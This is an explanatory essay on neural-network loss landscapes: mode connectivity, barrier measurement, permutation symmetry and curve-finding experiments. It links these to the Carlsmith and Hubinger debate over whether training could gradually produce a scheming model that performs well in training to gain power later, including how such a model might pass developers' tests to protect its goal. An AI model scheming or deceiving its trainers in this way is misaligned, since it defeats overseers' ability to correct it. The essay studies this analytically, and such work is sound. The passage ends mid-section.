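# Mode connectivity and monotonic interpolation as evidence that neural network loss landscapes have no barriers

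## Loss landscapes, barriers and paths between trained networks

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts from random values and changes them in small steps until the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data, is low. The *loss landscape* is the loss as a function of all the parameters. With two parameters, it would be a surface with hills and valleys. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, so this picture is only an analogy and is sometimes misleading.

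Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting values, usually end at different points of the landscape with about the same loss. Each of these points is called a *trained solution*, or mode. Since 2018 researchers have found paths of low loss between many of these solutions, which some take as evidence that barriers seldom block training. This matters to a dispute in AI safety over whether training could turn an honest model into a schemer, a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that several supposed oddities of neural networks also occur in simple linear models, but he counts the connection between modes among the relatively distinctive features of deep learning.

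### Gradient descent and what could stop it

Write θ for the list of all parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest from θ, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes it on a small random batch of examples at each step. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, treat the random order of the examples, and any random alteration of the images, as noise: two copies of one network, with identical starting values, take different routes if the noise differs.

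Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. At a local minimum, where no nearby setting has lower loss, the slope is zero, so exact gradient descent stays there even if a much lower point lies beyond a ridge. SGD can leave a local minimum because a step computed on one batch can raise the loss on the full data, and a large step can cross a narrow ridge. But to cross a high, wide ridge, SGD would have to take many uphill steps in a row, even though its steps point downhill on average.

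*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces this worry to Minsky and Papert, who complained in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that other researchers wrote as though getting trapped were rarely a serious problem. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) recounts a later line of theory that borrowed its mathematics from the physics of disordered magnets. This theory suggested instead that in very many dimensions, poor local minima become exponentially rare and are outnumbered by saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

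Escaping a poor point and moving between good solutions are separate problems, and a theorem about one may not solve the other. Sun and colleagues review proofs that certain networks have no "spurious valleys". A spurious valley is a connected piece of the set of parameter settings with loss at most c that contains no setting of lowest loss. If a network has no spurious valleys, some path leads from any starting point to the lowest loss without rising above the starting loss. But the proof they give for deep networks requires the last hidden layer to have at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 units for 50,000 images), and it places conditions on the activation function. Even very wide networks can have a milder kind of poor local minimum, a flat region where the loss starts to fall only after the parameters have moved some distance at constant loss.

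### Measuring a barrier

A path from solution A to solution B is a continuous curve γ(t) through parameter space, with γ(0) = A and γ(1) = B. Every point on it is a complete set of parameters, hence a network that one can run and test. The *barrier* on the path is the most by which the loss along it exceeds the loss at its ends:

barrier(γ) = max over t of { L(γ(t)) − [(1 − t)·L(A) + t·L(B)] }

The square bracket holds the interpolated loss of the ends, which changes linearly from L(A) to L(B). Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) use this form for straight lines in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. Frankle and colleagues instead subtract the average loss of the two ends, as do Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) in *BUMP*. The two versions agree if the ends have equal loss. But if A has loss 0.1, B has loss 0.3, and the loss rises steadily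 from one to the other, the average version gives a barrier of 0.1 (0.3 minus 0.2), while the interpolated version gives none. Entezari and colleagues prefer the interpolated version for this reason.

Researchers can't check every value of t, so they test a sample. Frankle and colleagues measure the error rate rather than the loss at 30 evenly spaced points on the line, and treat a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. Entezari and colleagues mostly report the rise at the midpoint, which they found was within 0.0001 of the maximum. In this literature, "no barrier" therefore means that any rise found is below a stated tolerance.

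The measured barrier depends more on the choice of path than on the choice of formula. The simplest path is the straight line, γ(t) = (1 − t)A + tB, along which every parameter moves evenly from its value in A to its value in B. If there is almost no barrier along this line, the two solutions show *linear mode connectivity*. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) defines the best path as the one with the lowest maximum loss among all possible paths. *Mode connectivity* requires only that the loss stay low along some path, usually a curved one.

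Computing the best path exactly is impractical in a space of millions of dimensions. Search methods return some path, and the barrier on it is an upper bound on the barrier of the best one. Finding a low path therefore shows that no barrier separates that pair of solutions, up to the tolerance and the spacing of the test points. Failing to find one doesn't show that a barrier exists, because the search may have been poor.

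### A ring, and two curves with a gap

A function of two variables makes the difference between the straight line and the best path concrete:

f(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²

The loss (x² + y² − 1)² is zero on the circle of radius 1 and positive elsewhere, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both solutions. The straight line between them runs through the points (1 − 2t, 0), where the loss is ((1 − 2t)² − 1)². This peaks at 1 when t = ½, at the centre of the circle. The path (cos πt, sin πt) follows the circle instead, and the loss stays at 0. The same two solutions therefore have a barrier of 1 along the straight line and 0 along the circle.

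Paths that can bend but not curve freely give barriers between those of a straight line and an unrestricted curve. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, often search among paths made of two straight segments that meet at one bend. On the ring, a bend at (0, 1) cuts the barrier from 1 to 0.25, and moving the bend out to about (0, 1.19) cuts it to 0.17. The ring also shows that gradient descent may not move along a path even when one exists. The gradient is zero everywhere on the circle, so gradient descent stays at (1, 0) once it arrives there.

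Some solutions cannot be connected by any path that avoids a barrier. Sun and colleagues discuss the smallest network possible, with one incoming weight w, one outgoing weight v, and loss (vw − 1)². Its solutions form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must take v through zero, where the loss is 1, so every path has a barrier of at least 1. Yet the loss on the straight line between these two points is ((1 − 2t)² − 1)², the same profile as on the line across the ring. A plot of the loss along a straight line therefore cannot show whether there is a path around the barrier.

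Linearly connected solutions are said to lie in the same *basin*, a region of low loss within which straight lines between solutions have almost no barrier. Basins have less definite boundaries than the word suggests. If the tolerance for a barrier is above zero, A can share a basin with B, and B with C, while A and C do not share one. On the ring, for example, two points ten degrees apart have a barrier of less than 0.0001 on the line between them, and eighteen such steps lead from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but the barrier on the direct line between those endpoints is 1. Curved paths avoid this problem because, as Draxler and colleagues point out, a path from A to B followed by one from B to C is a path from A to C, and its highest loss is the higher of the two maxima.

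### Swapping hidden units

Some barriers on straight lines come from nothing more than the order in which a network's units happen to stand. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes the absolute value |x| as

relu(x) + relu(−x)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit has incoming weight 1 and handles positive inputs; the second has incoming weight −1 and handles negative ones. Both outgoing weights are 1. Now swap the units. The incoming weights become (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1), the sum is the same, and the network still computes |x|, but it sits at a different point in parameter space.

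The average of the two settings has incoming weights (0, 0), so it outputs 0 for every input. At x = 1 and x = −1, the correct output is 1, so the squared error is 1. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the network outputs |1 − 2t|·|x|, which is half the correct value at t = 1/4. The straight line between the two settings therefore has a barrier of 1, even though both compute the same function, and undoing the swap removes the barrier.

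Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called *permutation symmetry*. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) express it with a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a list. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and the next layer has weights V, then replacing W by PW, b by Pb and V by VPᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because the next layer undoes the reordering. A layer of d units has d! orderings. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units therefore has about 10^3498 equivalent settings, and for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Ainsworth and colleagues count 10^55109. Nothing makes independent training runs arrive at the same ordering, so *matching* reorders one network's units to line up with another's before drawing a straight line between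 the two networks' weights.

Some barriers created by a swap remain even on curved paths. In the |x| network, the first unit's incoming weight has to go from 1 to −1, so it must pass through zero on any path. At that point the one remaining unit can respond to positive inputs or to negative ones but not to both, and the error averaged over the two inputs is at least ½. Adding a third, idle unit removes the barrier, because the spare can replace each of the others in turn while that unit's incoming weight changes sign. Entezari and colleagues cite a more general result by Şimşek and colleagues: if the smallest networks that fit the data perfectly have isolated minima that are all permutations of one another, one extra unit in each layer is enough to connect those minima. The number of units per layer, or width, also comes up repeatedly in the experiments on real networks.

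Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list symmetries other than permutation, including rescaling. With relu units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Rescaling can create a high loss barrier on the straight line between two equivalent networks. In the one-unit network above, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on a continuous curve of perfect solutions, yet halfway along the line between them the loss is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that this barrier can be arbitrarily large for a broad class of networks. Entezari and colleagues doubt that rescaling matters much in practice, because SGD tends towards balanced weights and so is much more likely to reach some rescalings than others, whereas it reaches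 all orderings of the units with equal probability.

### Why isolated minima seemed likely, and what came instead

Before 2018, researchers usually pictured a trained network as a point at the bottom of its own valley. Garipov and colleagues explain this view by noting that the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and that the loss is high on the straight line between two of them. Plots also supported the view, since a flat slice through three independently trained networks shows each in a separate pit with high loss all around. But the slice covers only two dimensions of a space with millions, so it leaves out nearly every route between the pits.

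Three findings have since complicated that picture. The first is mode connectivity. In 2018, Draxler et al. and Garipov et al. independently reported curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained image classifiers. Most of the later evidence also comes from classifiers, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).

The second concerns straight lines. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if networks are wide enough, most SGD solutions have no barrier on the line between them once their units are in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues then found such orderings, but Kiss and colleagues note that they initially did so only for very wide networks with a particular kind of normalization.

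*Monotonic linear interpolation*, the third, involves a single training run. The loss often falls all the way along the straight line from the random starting parameters to the final ones, though Sun and colleagues mention an occasional small bump near the start. Because one end of this line is an untrained network with high loss, the test is whether the loss ever rises, and the barrier formula above would be the wrong tool. If the loss started at 2.3, drifted down to 2.0 nine tenths of the way along, and then dropped to 0, it would never have risen, but the formula would report a barrier of about 1.8.

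## Whether small improving steps can turn a model into a schemer

The dispute over schemers is partly about whether gradient descent can produce one through small changes that each improve a model's score. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls this score "reward", a term he uses loosely for whatever feedback the gradients come from, so a lower loss also counts as a higher reward. He gives a gut estimate of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer if the model is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than a human, and aware of its own situation.

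On his account, a schemer needs three things. It has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards, which he calls situational awareness. It has to care about what happens after the *episode*, the period over which training pushes it to care about the results of its actions. And it has to believe that earning reward now will give it, or other AIs, more power to pursue its goal later. Such a model works for reward whatever its goal is, so a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to good performance in training.

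Training might create such a goal because it makes the model work for reward, or the goal might arise for an unrelated reason and lead to scheming only afterwards. The incrementalism objection applies to the first case.

### The incrementalism objection

Carlsmith imagines developers training an AI to help with science honestly and harmlessly. Before the AI understands that it is in training, it develops the slightly wrong goal of satisfying its curiosity within the current episode. Curiosity sometimes lowers its reward, so training will eventually change this goal. One possible change makes the AI care about the intended task, and another makes it care about reward for its own sake. A third lengthens the time horizon of its curiosity until the AI wants to keep learning long after the episode ends. If the AI then concludes that it must do well now to get through training with this goal intact,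 its reward goes up.

The trouble is that the gradient only carries information about tiny changes. Write J(θ) for the reward of a model with parameters θ. For a small change δ,

J(θ + δ) ≈ J(θ) + ∇J(θ)·δ

A schemer elsewhere in parameter space may earn far more reward than the present model, but that does not affect the gradient at the present model's parameters, θ. Carlsmith therefore argues that training the model into a schemer seems to require a continuous path between the two, which training can follow in tiny steps that each improve the reward. In symbols, the path γ(t) runs from γ(0) = θ to the schemer at γ(1), and the reward J(γ(t)) keeps rising along it.

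Turning a model into a schemer through small improving steps requires more than mode connectivity. The paths that researchers have found between trained solutions are nearly flat, whereas here every step must increase reward. A plateau in reward would block the path, as would a dip, which is equivalent to a barrier in the loss.

Suppose training stretches the AI's horizon in the curiosity example from an hour to a day. If the AI has no prospect of escaping further modification within a day, Carlsmith doubts that the longer horizon would make it scheme, so its reward might not change. The reward might even fall. Elsewhere he describes a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it sometime in the next century, which training would penalize. Carlsmith doesn't connect the two examples, but they suggest that a horizon long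 enough to distract a model but too short to make it scheme could earn less reward than a much shorter or much longer one. Training could avoid this middle range by removing the time limit in one step, but he thinks it unclear whether the adjustments a gradient reflects include a structural change like that.

Carlsmith also draws an analogy with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. Carlsmith thinks a small enough change to the strengths of the man's synapses couldn't turn him into a longtermist, someone who gives priority to the far future. One difficulty is that the man's habits and impulses may all fit his present life, so changing one goal would leave most of him as he was. Some analyses of scheming treat a model as a planning engine with a separate slot for the goal, so that changing the goal redirects the whole engine. Carlsmith is sceptical that humans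 work like this. If AI models don't either, training also has to build the machinery for reasoning from a distant goal to good behaviour now.

The family man analogy covers only a single tweak, though. Training makes many thousands of them, and no single step turns a random network into a working image classifier either. The analogy doesn't show whether a model could become a schemer through a sequence of tweaks that each improve it. Carlsmith remarks that human longtermists start out with values quite similar to those of people who mostly think short-term.

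### Hubinger's gold coins

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) thinks a model could easily turn into roughly what Carlsmith calls a schemer. He gives the example of a model that wants gold coins in the current episode. Its goals only roughly match what its trainers want, but it has learned enough about the world to understand the training process. It therefore knows more about what earns reward than it uses when it acts. Gradient descent can close this gap by making it want gold coins "forever onwards". The model then works out that it should do what its trainers want for now and collect its coins later, so it performs as well as its knowledge allows. Hubinger calls this "a really short and simple modification" because the model already has the planning ability it needs.

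He compares it with a model that comes to care about whatever its trainers want. To produce that model, training has to give it exactly the right goal. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but could be a human. A model that made a similar mistake would lose reward until training corrected it. A long-term goal doesn't have to be so exact, because any of a huge number would lead the model to do what training rewards.

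Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, replies that Hubinger's example relies on "one simple change", removing the time limit, whereas answering the objection requires lengthening the limit gradually, with each stage increasing reward. A change that is simple to describe can still require the parameters to move a long way, with no gain in reward until the change is complete.

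Hubinger says that the likelihood of a path depends on how many changes it needs and how much each one improves performance. When an audience member asked whether training could replace a model's old goals continuously, he said that it could, with a new circuit forming alongside the old ones, getting better results, and gradually coming to determine the model's actions. But he was talking about the model whose goal is to do what its trainers want. The same mechanism could perhaps spread a long-term goal, if a circuit that planned for that goal already existed and planned well enough to favor the behavior that training rewards. It doesn't explain how training would build such a circuit while it was still too weak to improve performance.

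One commenter on the talk gives a different reason to doubt that making goals long-term is easy. A model may learn some goals that only make sense at a certain time, such as wrapping up a task near the end of an episode. Extending such a goal over all time might not produce anything the model could pursue.

### Evolving an eye, and finding a way

Carlsmith does not think the objection rules out small improving steps producing a schemer, partly because people are bad at judging what such steps cannot reach. His example is people who believed that eyes could not have evolved because they overlooked intermediate stages that were useful in themselves. A patch of light-sensitive cells already helps an animal, and a patch at the bottom of a shallow pit also lets it tell where the light comes from. Someone who imagines only the time horizon changing may be making the same mistake, since training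 can change millions of a network's parameters at once in combinations that have no name.

Carlsmith adds that SGD may work as well as it does because very high-dimensional spaces routinely contain routes that nobody would have predicted, so SGD may "find a way". He credits this point to Richard Ngo, another writer on AI risk, but warns that Ngo may not endorse his wording.

Theorists expect poor local minima to be rare in very many dimensions, which lends this some support, and a crude calculation shows why. Suppose that, at a point where the gradient is zero, the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each of n directions, independently of the others. The point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in all n, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for twenty directions and effectively zero for a million. Real curvatures are not independent, so the number itself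 means little.

Even if the calculation were exact, it would show only that training can usually keep improving, not where the improvements lead. The extra dimensions that might contain a route to a schemer also contain routes to models that earn more reward honestly, and training can take only one of these routes.

Carlsmith treats this as a question of which high-reward model is nearest, meaning the one SGD would move towards. Many different goals could motivate scheming, which makes it more likely that the nearest such model is a schemer. Similarly, if there are a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles and only ten Mexican ones, the nearest is probably Chinese. But earlier training has already pointed the model roughly towards its task, and a model that pursues round gold things is close to one that pursues gold coins. If the model is a tangle of habits suited to short episodes,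 it should also be easier to redirect towards another short-term aim than a long-term one. Schemer-like goals may also all be far away, like restaurants in the same distant neighbourhood. Each of them requires a model with short-term goals to adopt a longer horizon, so if that takes a large change to the model, none of them is near.

If the reply is fully right and SGD can reach whatever kind of model it favours, the outcome depends on what training favours in the end, not on the path. Hubinger thinks simplicity favours schemers, because almost any simple long-term goal can motivate scheming. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. So a landscape without barriers would not by itself make schemers likely.

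Carlsmith calls incrementalism "a serious objection" in his summary and a relatively strong one in the later discussion. There he also says that he hasn't attempted an in-depth analysis and can't rule out the gradual transition. His assessment seems about right. Nobody in this exchange has described a path on which every step towards scheming is an improvement. But the case that no such path exists rests on a few imagined examples, and the history of the eye is a good reason not to trust those very far.

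### A long-term goal that arises for other reasons

The objection is much weaker if the model acquires a long-term goal before that goal has anything to do with scheming. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that learns to want gold coins over all time. While it doesn't know that other episodes exist, it may earn exactly as much reward with this goal as it would if it wanted coins only in the current episode. Later it learns about the training process and realizes that it can get more coins in the long run by doing what training rewards for now. The goal can also arise after the model understands training, as when a scientist AI gradually comes to want to understand as much about the universe as it can. Training doesn't have to reward a series of half-formed schemers in either case.

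Carlsmith suggests that a model may form goals with no time limit because adding a limit may take extra work. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may still have the goal of solving a problem after the five minutes are up. However, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they reduce reward in the episode, and developers can look for such goals deliberately. For example, they could offer the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now, and train it to refuse.

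This test works only until the model understands training, because a schemer could then refuse the offer to protect its goal. Developers may not know when a model reaches that point, and one that has learned from huge amounts of text may be close to it from the start. Developers may also overlook some long-term goals that need testing. Carlsmith thinks the claim that a suitably ambitious goal would appear is one of the weaker parts of this story, but he still calls the story "a real concern".

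Carlsmith also describes a case on the border between the two origins. A long-term drive appears among many others and starts some schemer-like planning in part of the model. Once that planning works, giving it slightly more influence slightly increases reward, so gradient descent can strengthen it step by step. Carlsmith would class the goal as one that arose for other reasons. Incrementalism makes it hard to see how training could build a scheming mechanism from nothing, but it is little obstacle to strengthening one that already works.

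### Path dependence

Carlsmith's discussion of incrementalism doesn't mention mode connectivity, but a similar claim appears in a related debate about whether the path training takes affects the final model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small early differences can produce models that handle unfamiliar inputs differently, whereas when it is low, similar training runs produce much the same model, whatever the models learned first.

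Hebbar and Hubinger list "an abundance of low loss paths between seemingly dissimilar solutions" among possible reasons for low path dependence. Their note explains that dissimilar solutions divide the task into circuits differently, and gives the argument that paths are always abundant in high-dimensional spaces. If that is right, training can move a network from its first strategy along a low-loss path to one that training favours more. But they cite no experiment for this mechanism and remain mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is.

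Hubinger puts the idea more strongly in his talk, saying that in the low-path-dependence case, the space of models may have so many dimensions that training can "essentially access the whole manifold of minimal loss solutions" and settle on the simplest. He leans slightly towards this view, but argues that training favours schemers whether or not it is true. His gold coins example comes from his analysis of high path dependence, where the order of the steps matters.

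The evidence he cites is mixed. In *grokking*, a network trains for a long time on an arithmetic task without learning the general rule, then converges on the exact algorithm, which suggests that its early history hardly mattered. But copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalize very differently, and reinforcement learning with an identical setup can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

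A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post reports training a two-layer network, 500 units wide, on toy data, with a penalty on large weights for only about the first 100 steps. The network settled on a way of dividing the data that persisted for at least 5,000 more steps after the penalty was removed, which the commenter takes as evidence of path dependence even in a very simple setting. This could have happened without a barrier, because once a network fits its data, the gradient can become so small that the network stays where it is even though the loss around it is nearly flat. Another commenter suggests that path dependence may be low for loss and moderate to high for behaviour. That would fit a landscape in which training reliably reaches the same loss by different strategies.

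The most explicit use of connectivity results in this debate is *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* (2023), a post written, by its own account, in about two hours. It proposes that fine-tuning can be treated as roughly path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. It then guesses that fine-tuning the largest language models of the time would not meet this condition, because developers stopped pretraining them well before convergence. The post is about fine-tuning in general and does not discuss schemers.

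The post's reasoning also makes it harder to use connectivity against the incrementalism objection. The post treats a linear connection as a sign that two models work in similar ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that a lack of linear connectivity between two models implies that they use dissimilar mechanisms. If so, finding no barrier on the straight line between two networks may mean only that they had the same strategy all along, but the no-barrier argument requires paths between different strategies.

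### The inference in four steps

None of these writers sets out a complete argument from mode connectivity to schemers. The version below is a reconstruction, which joins the findings about loss landscapes to the reply that SGD may find a way. Its conclusion is that barriers will rarely stop gradient descent from turning a model that doesn't scheme into one that does. To get there it needs four claims:

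1. Low-loss paths exist between separately trained solutions. The curved paths reported since 2018 are the main evidence for this.

2. Training can follow these paths. The ring example showed that a path alone is not enough: something, such as a slight slope or the noise in SGD, has to carry the parameters in the right direction.

3. The paths join networks with different strategies. An honest model and a schemer may behave alike in training for entirely different reasons, so a path between two networks that solve a task in the same way is not enough.

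4. The same holds for reward. Most of the experiments measure loss on a fixed set of examples, whereas a schemer's advantage comes from the reward its own behaviour earns, and that reward can be so flat that its gradient almost vanishes.

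## Curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks

The reconstructed argument starts from the claim that low-loss paths exist between separately trained solutions. Before 2018 the evidence was limited. Freeman and Bruna had built low-loss chains between small networks for handwritten digits and next-word prediction. But Garipov and colleagues report that Freeman and Bruna struggled to reach even 80% test accuracy with their method when they tried AlexNet, an older image classifier, on harder images. Two groups then did much better by training the path itself.

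### Training a curve between two fixed networks

Garipov and colleagues start with two finished networks, A and B, which they trained with the same settings from different random starting values. They keep both fixed and add a third complete set of weights, C, which determines the shape of the path. In one version the path consists of two straight segments, from A to C and from C to B. In the other it is a quadratic Bezier curve:

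γ(t) = (1 − t)²·A + 2t(1 − t)·C + t²·B

This curve leaves A in the direction of C and arrives at B from the direction of C, usually without passing through C. The search changes only C, and its aim is to make the average loss along the path as low as possible. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the weights γ(t) and run that network on a batch of training examples.
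3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights, multiply it by the share of C in γ(t), which is 2t(1 − t) for the Bezier curve, and move C a small step the opposite way.

This is ordinary SGD with one extra multiplication, and a pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in normal training.

A low average along the path could still hide a narrow spike, so Garipov and colleagues then test 121 evenly spaced points and record the highest value. The table gives their results for VGG-16 and several ResNets, all standard image classifiers. The datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small photographs in ten and a hundred classes. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, and the figure for the endpoints is the worse of the two.

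| Network and data | Training loss: ends | Highest on line | Highest on Bezier curve | Test error: ends | Highest on line | Highest on Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% |
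| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 99% | 26.1% |

The worst VGG-16 networks on the straight line were no better than random guessing, which gives 90% error with ten classes and 99% with a hundred. On the curve, the training loss barely rose and the test error rose by less than two percentage points. The two-segment paths did almost as well, except that the Wide ResNet's test error reached 10.4% at the worst point on the path, though its training loss stayed low. A recurrent network that predicts the next word showed the same pattern. Its test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, was 79 at the ends, 616 at the worst point on the line and 84 at the worst point on the curve.

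The paths are not unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks placed the bend at points 29.6 apart, when the ends were only 50 apart. In a network with 300 to 1,000 units per layer, adding units brought the highest loss on the curve closer to the loss at the ends and made the curve shorter relative to the straight line. The networks in each pair shared their training settings, but Gotmare and colleagues later used the same method on networks trained with different optimizers and batch sizes.

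### Relaxing a chain of networks

Draxler and colleagues borrowed their method from chemistry, where researchers use it to find how a molecule changes from one stable arrangement to another. A row of networks, called pivots, starts out evenly spaced on the straight line from A to B. Gradient descent then moves each pivot downhill, but only at right angles to the path. If the pivots could also move along the path, they would slide down towards A and B, leaving none on the ridge in between. After each step the method spaces the pivots out again, and it occasionally adds new ones where the loss between two neighbours is well above what would be expected from their own losses. One full search takes about as much computation as training the network once.

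Such a search can get stuck on a poor path. Draxler and colleagues therefore trained ten networks of each architecture, searched for paths from one to the other nine, and then looked for ways around the worst path. They replaced a direct path with a detour through a third network if the detour had a lower barrier. The barriers they report are only for the best paths they found.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the solutions and 0.032 at the highest point of the paths, and the test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For a 100-layer DenseNet, another image classifier, the loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026. These increases in loss are tiny compared with an untrained network's loss of 2.3 on this dataset. Loss along the straight line between solutions is reported only in plots, which show a high barrier. Deeper and wider networks generally had lower barriers.

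"Essentially no barriers" describes the CIFAR-10 results fairly but somewhat overstates those for CIFAR-100. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose from 0.043 at the ends of the path to 0.298 at its highest point. That peak is well below the 4.6 of an untrained network, but it is about seven times the loss at the ends. During the original training, the loss first fell below 0.298 at epoch 71 of 136, so the worst network on the path fits its training data about as well as one halfway through training. Its test error is only two percentage points higher than at the ends. Someone who wants to average networks may not mind such a rise, but gradient descent on the training loss would not climb it.

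### Different functions, or one function re-expressed

A path between networks A and B is less interesting if every network on it makes the same predictions as A or B. Garipov and colleagues give an example for ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights in every layer by t and the biases in layer i by tⁱ multiplies the output of an n-layer network by tⁿ. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy stays the same until t reaches zero. Scaling A down to zero this way and then scaling B up from zero gives a path on which accuracy falls below that of the less accurate endpoint only where all the parameters are zero.

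The loss rises on this path even though accuracy stays constant, because outputs close to zero give every class nearly the same probability. With ten classes, the loss approaches ln 10, or about 2.3. Constant accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of a connection than constant loss.

To test whether their own curves are like this, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of A with those of a network further along the curve. If both computed the same function, averaging would change nothing. With ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of the pair began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From about 40% of the way, the pair did as well as A averaged with B. They also averaged the predictions of 50 networks from a two-segment path. The error was 21.0%, the same as for three independently trained networks and lower than the 22.0% for the two ends. Networks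 on the path must therefore make different mistakes from those at the ends.

The solutions Draxler and colleagues connected were also distinct. For ResNets and DenseNets, the sets of test images that any two solutions misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

But two classifiers that rely on the same features of an image can still make different mistakes on borderline cases. Neither group tested which features their networks relied on, and it would take experiments designed for that purpose to find out whether a curve can join networks that rely on different ones.

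### Why spare units help

In the one-unit network with loss (vw − 1)², every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) had a barrier. Suppose the network gets a second hidden unit, so that the loss becomes (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ − 1)². Now let both the incoming and the outgoing weights follow

(v₁, v₂) = (w₁, w₂) = (cos πt, sin πt)

The first unit's weights are both 1 at t = 0 and both −1 at t = 1, and the second unit is idle at both ends. Along the path, v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = cos² πt + sin² πt = 1, so the loss is zero throughout. At t = 1/2, the second unit produces all of the output while the first unit's weights pass through zero and change sign.

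Draxler and colleagues suggest that, similarly, when one weight in a large network changes a little, millions of others can adjust to compensate, and that repeating this many times could move the weights far from where they started. This explanation is plausible but unproven in general, though *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* reviews proofs for more restricted cases.

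Freeman and Bruna showed in 2017 that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any two solutions are connected by a path along which the loss stays below a bound. According to Garipov and colleagues, the bound depends on the number of parameters and the smoothness of the data, and the result does not readily extend to deeper networks, which include almost all of those in the experiments above.

Kuditipudi and colleagues covered deep relu networks in 2019, on the condition that both solutions are *dropout stable*. Roughly, this means that one can switch off a large share of the units in each layer, rescale the rest, and see little rise in the loss. With a single hidden layer, and two networks that can each manage with half their units, the path is easy to construct:

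1. Reduce the outgoing weights of half of A's units to zero and adjust those of the other half to compensate.
2. Change the incoming weights of the idle units to those of the half that B can manage with. Nothing happens to the output, because the idle units have no outgoing weights yet.
3. Shift the outgoing weights gradually from A's units to B's. The output moves in a straight line from that of the reduced A to that of the reduced B.
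4. Bring in the rest of B's units in the same way.

The usual losses are convex in the output, so the loss of a blend of two outputs is never higher than the same blend of their losses. The loss on this path therefore never exceeds the highest loss among A, B and their reduced versions, even if A and B have their units in different orders.

Researchers can measure dropout stability in a trained network, unlike many theoretical assumptions. Shevchenko and Mondelli observed that SGD solutions come closer to dropout stability as networks get wider. Nguyen and colleagues later replaced it with a milder condition, which allows the smaller networks to be trained further before their loss is measured. This seems the most promising explanation for real networks. However, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues write in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026) that the theory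 still covers only fairly simple image classifiers and makes strong assumptions.

Nguyen's theorems of 2019 and 2021 give a stronger guarantee, but under a condition that ordinary networks do not meet. They concern *sublevel sets*, each of which contains all parameter settings with loss at most some value c. If every sublevel set is connected, any two solutions are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds that of the worse one, so there is no barrier between them. The 2019 theorem proves that the sublevel sets are connected for networks with piecewise linear activations and layers that narrow towards the output, provided that the first hidden layer has more than twice as many units as there are training examples. The 2021 theorem requires only one more unit than there are examples, but that is still 50,001 units for CIFAR-10. In the width experiment by Garipov and colleagues, 1,000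 units were enough for a good curve.

### Paths made from continuous symmetries

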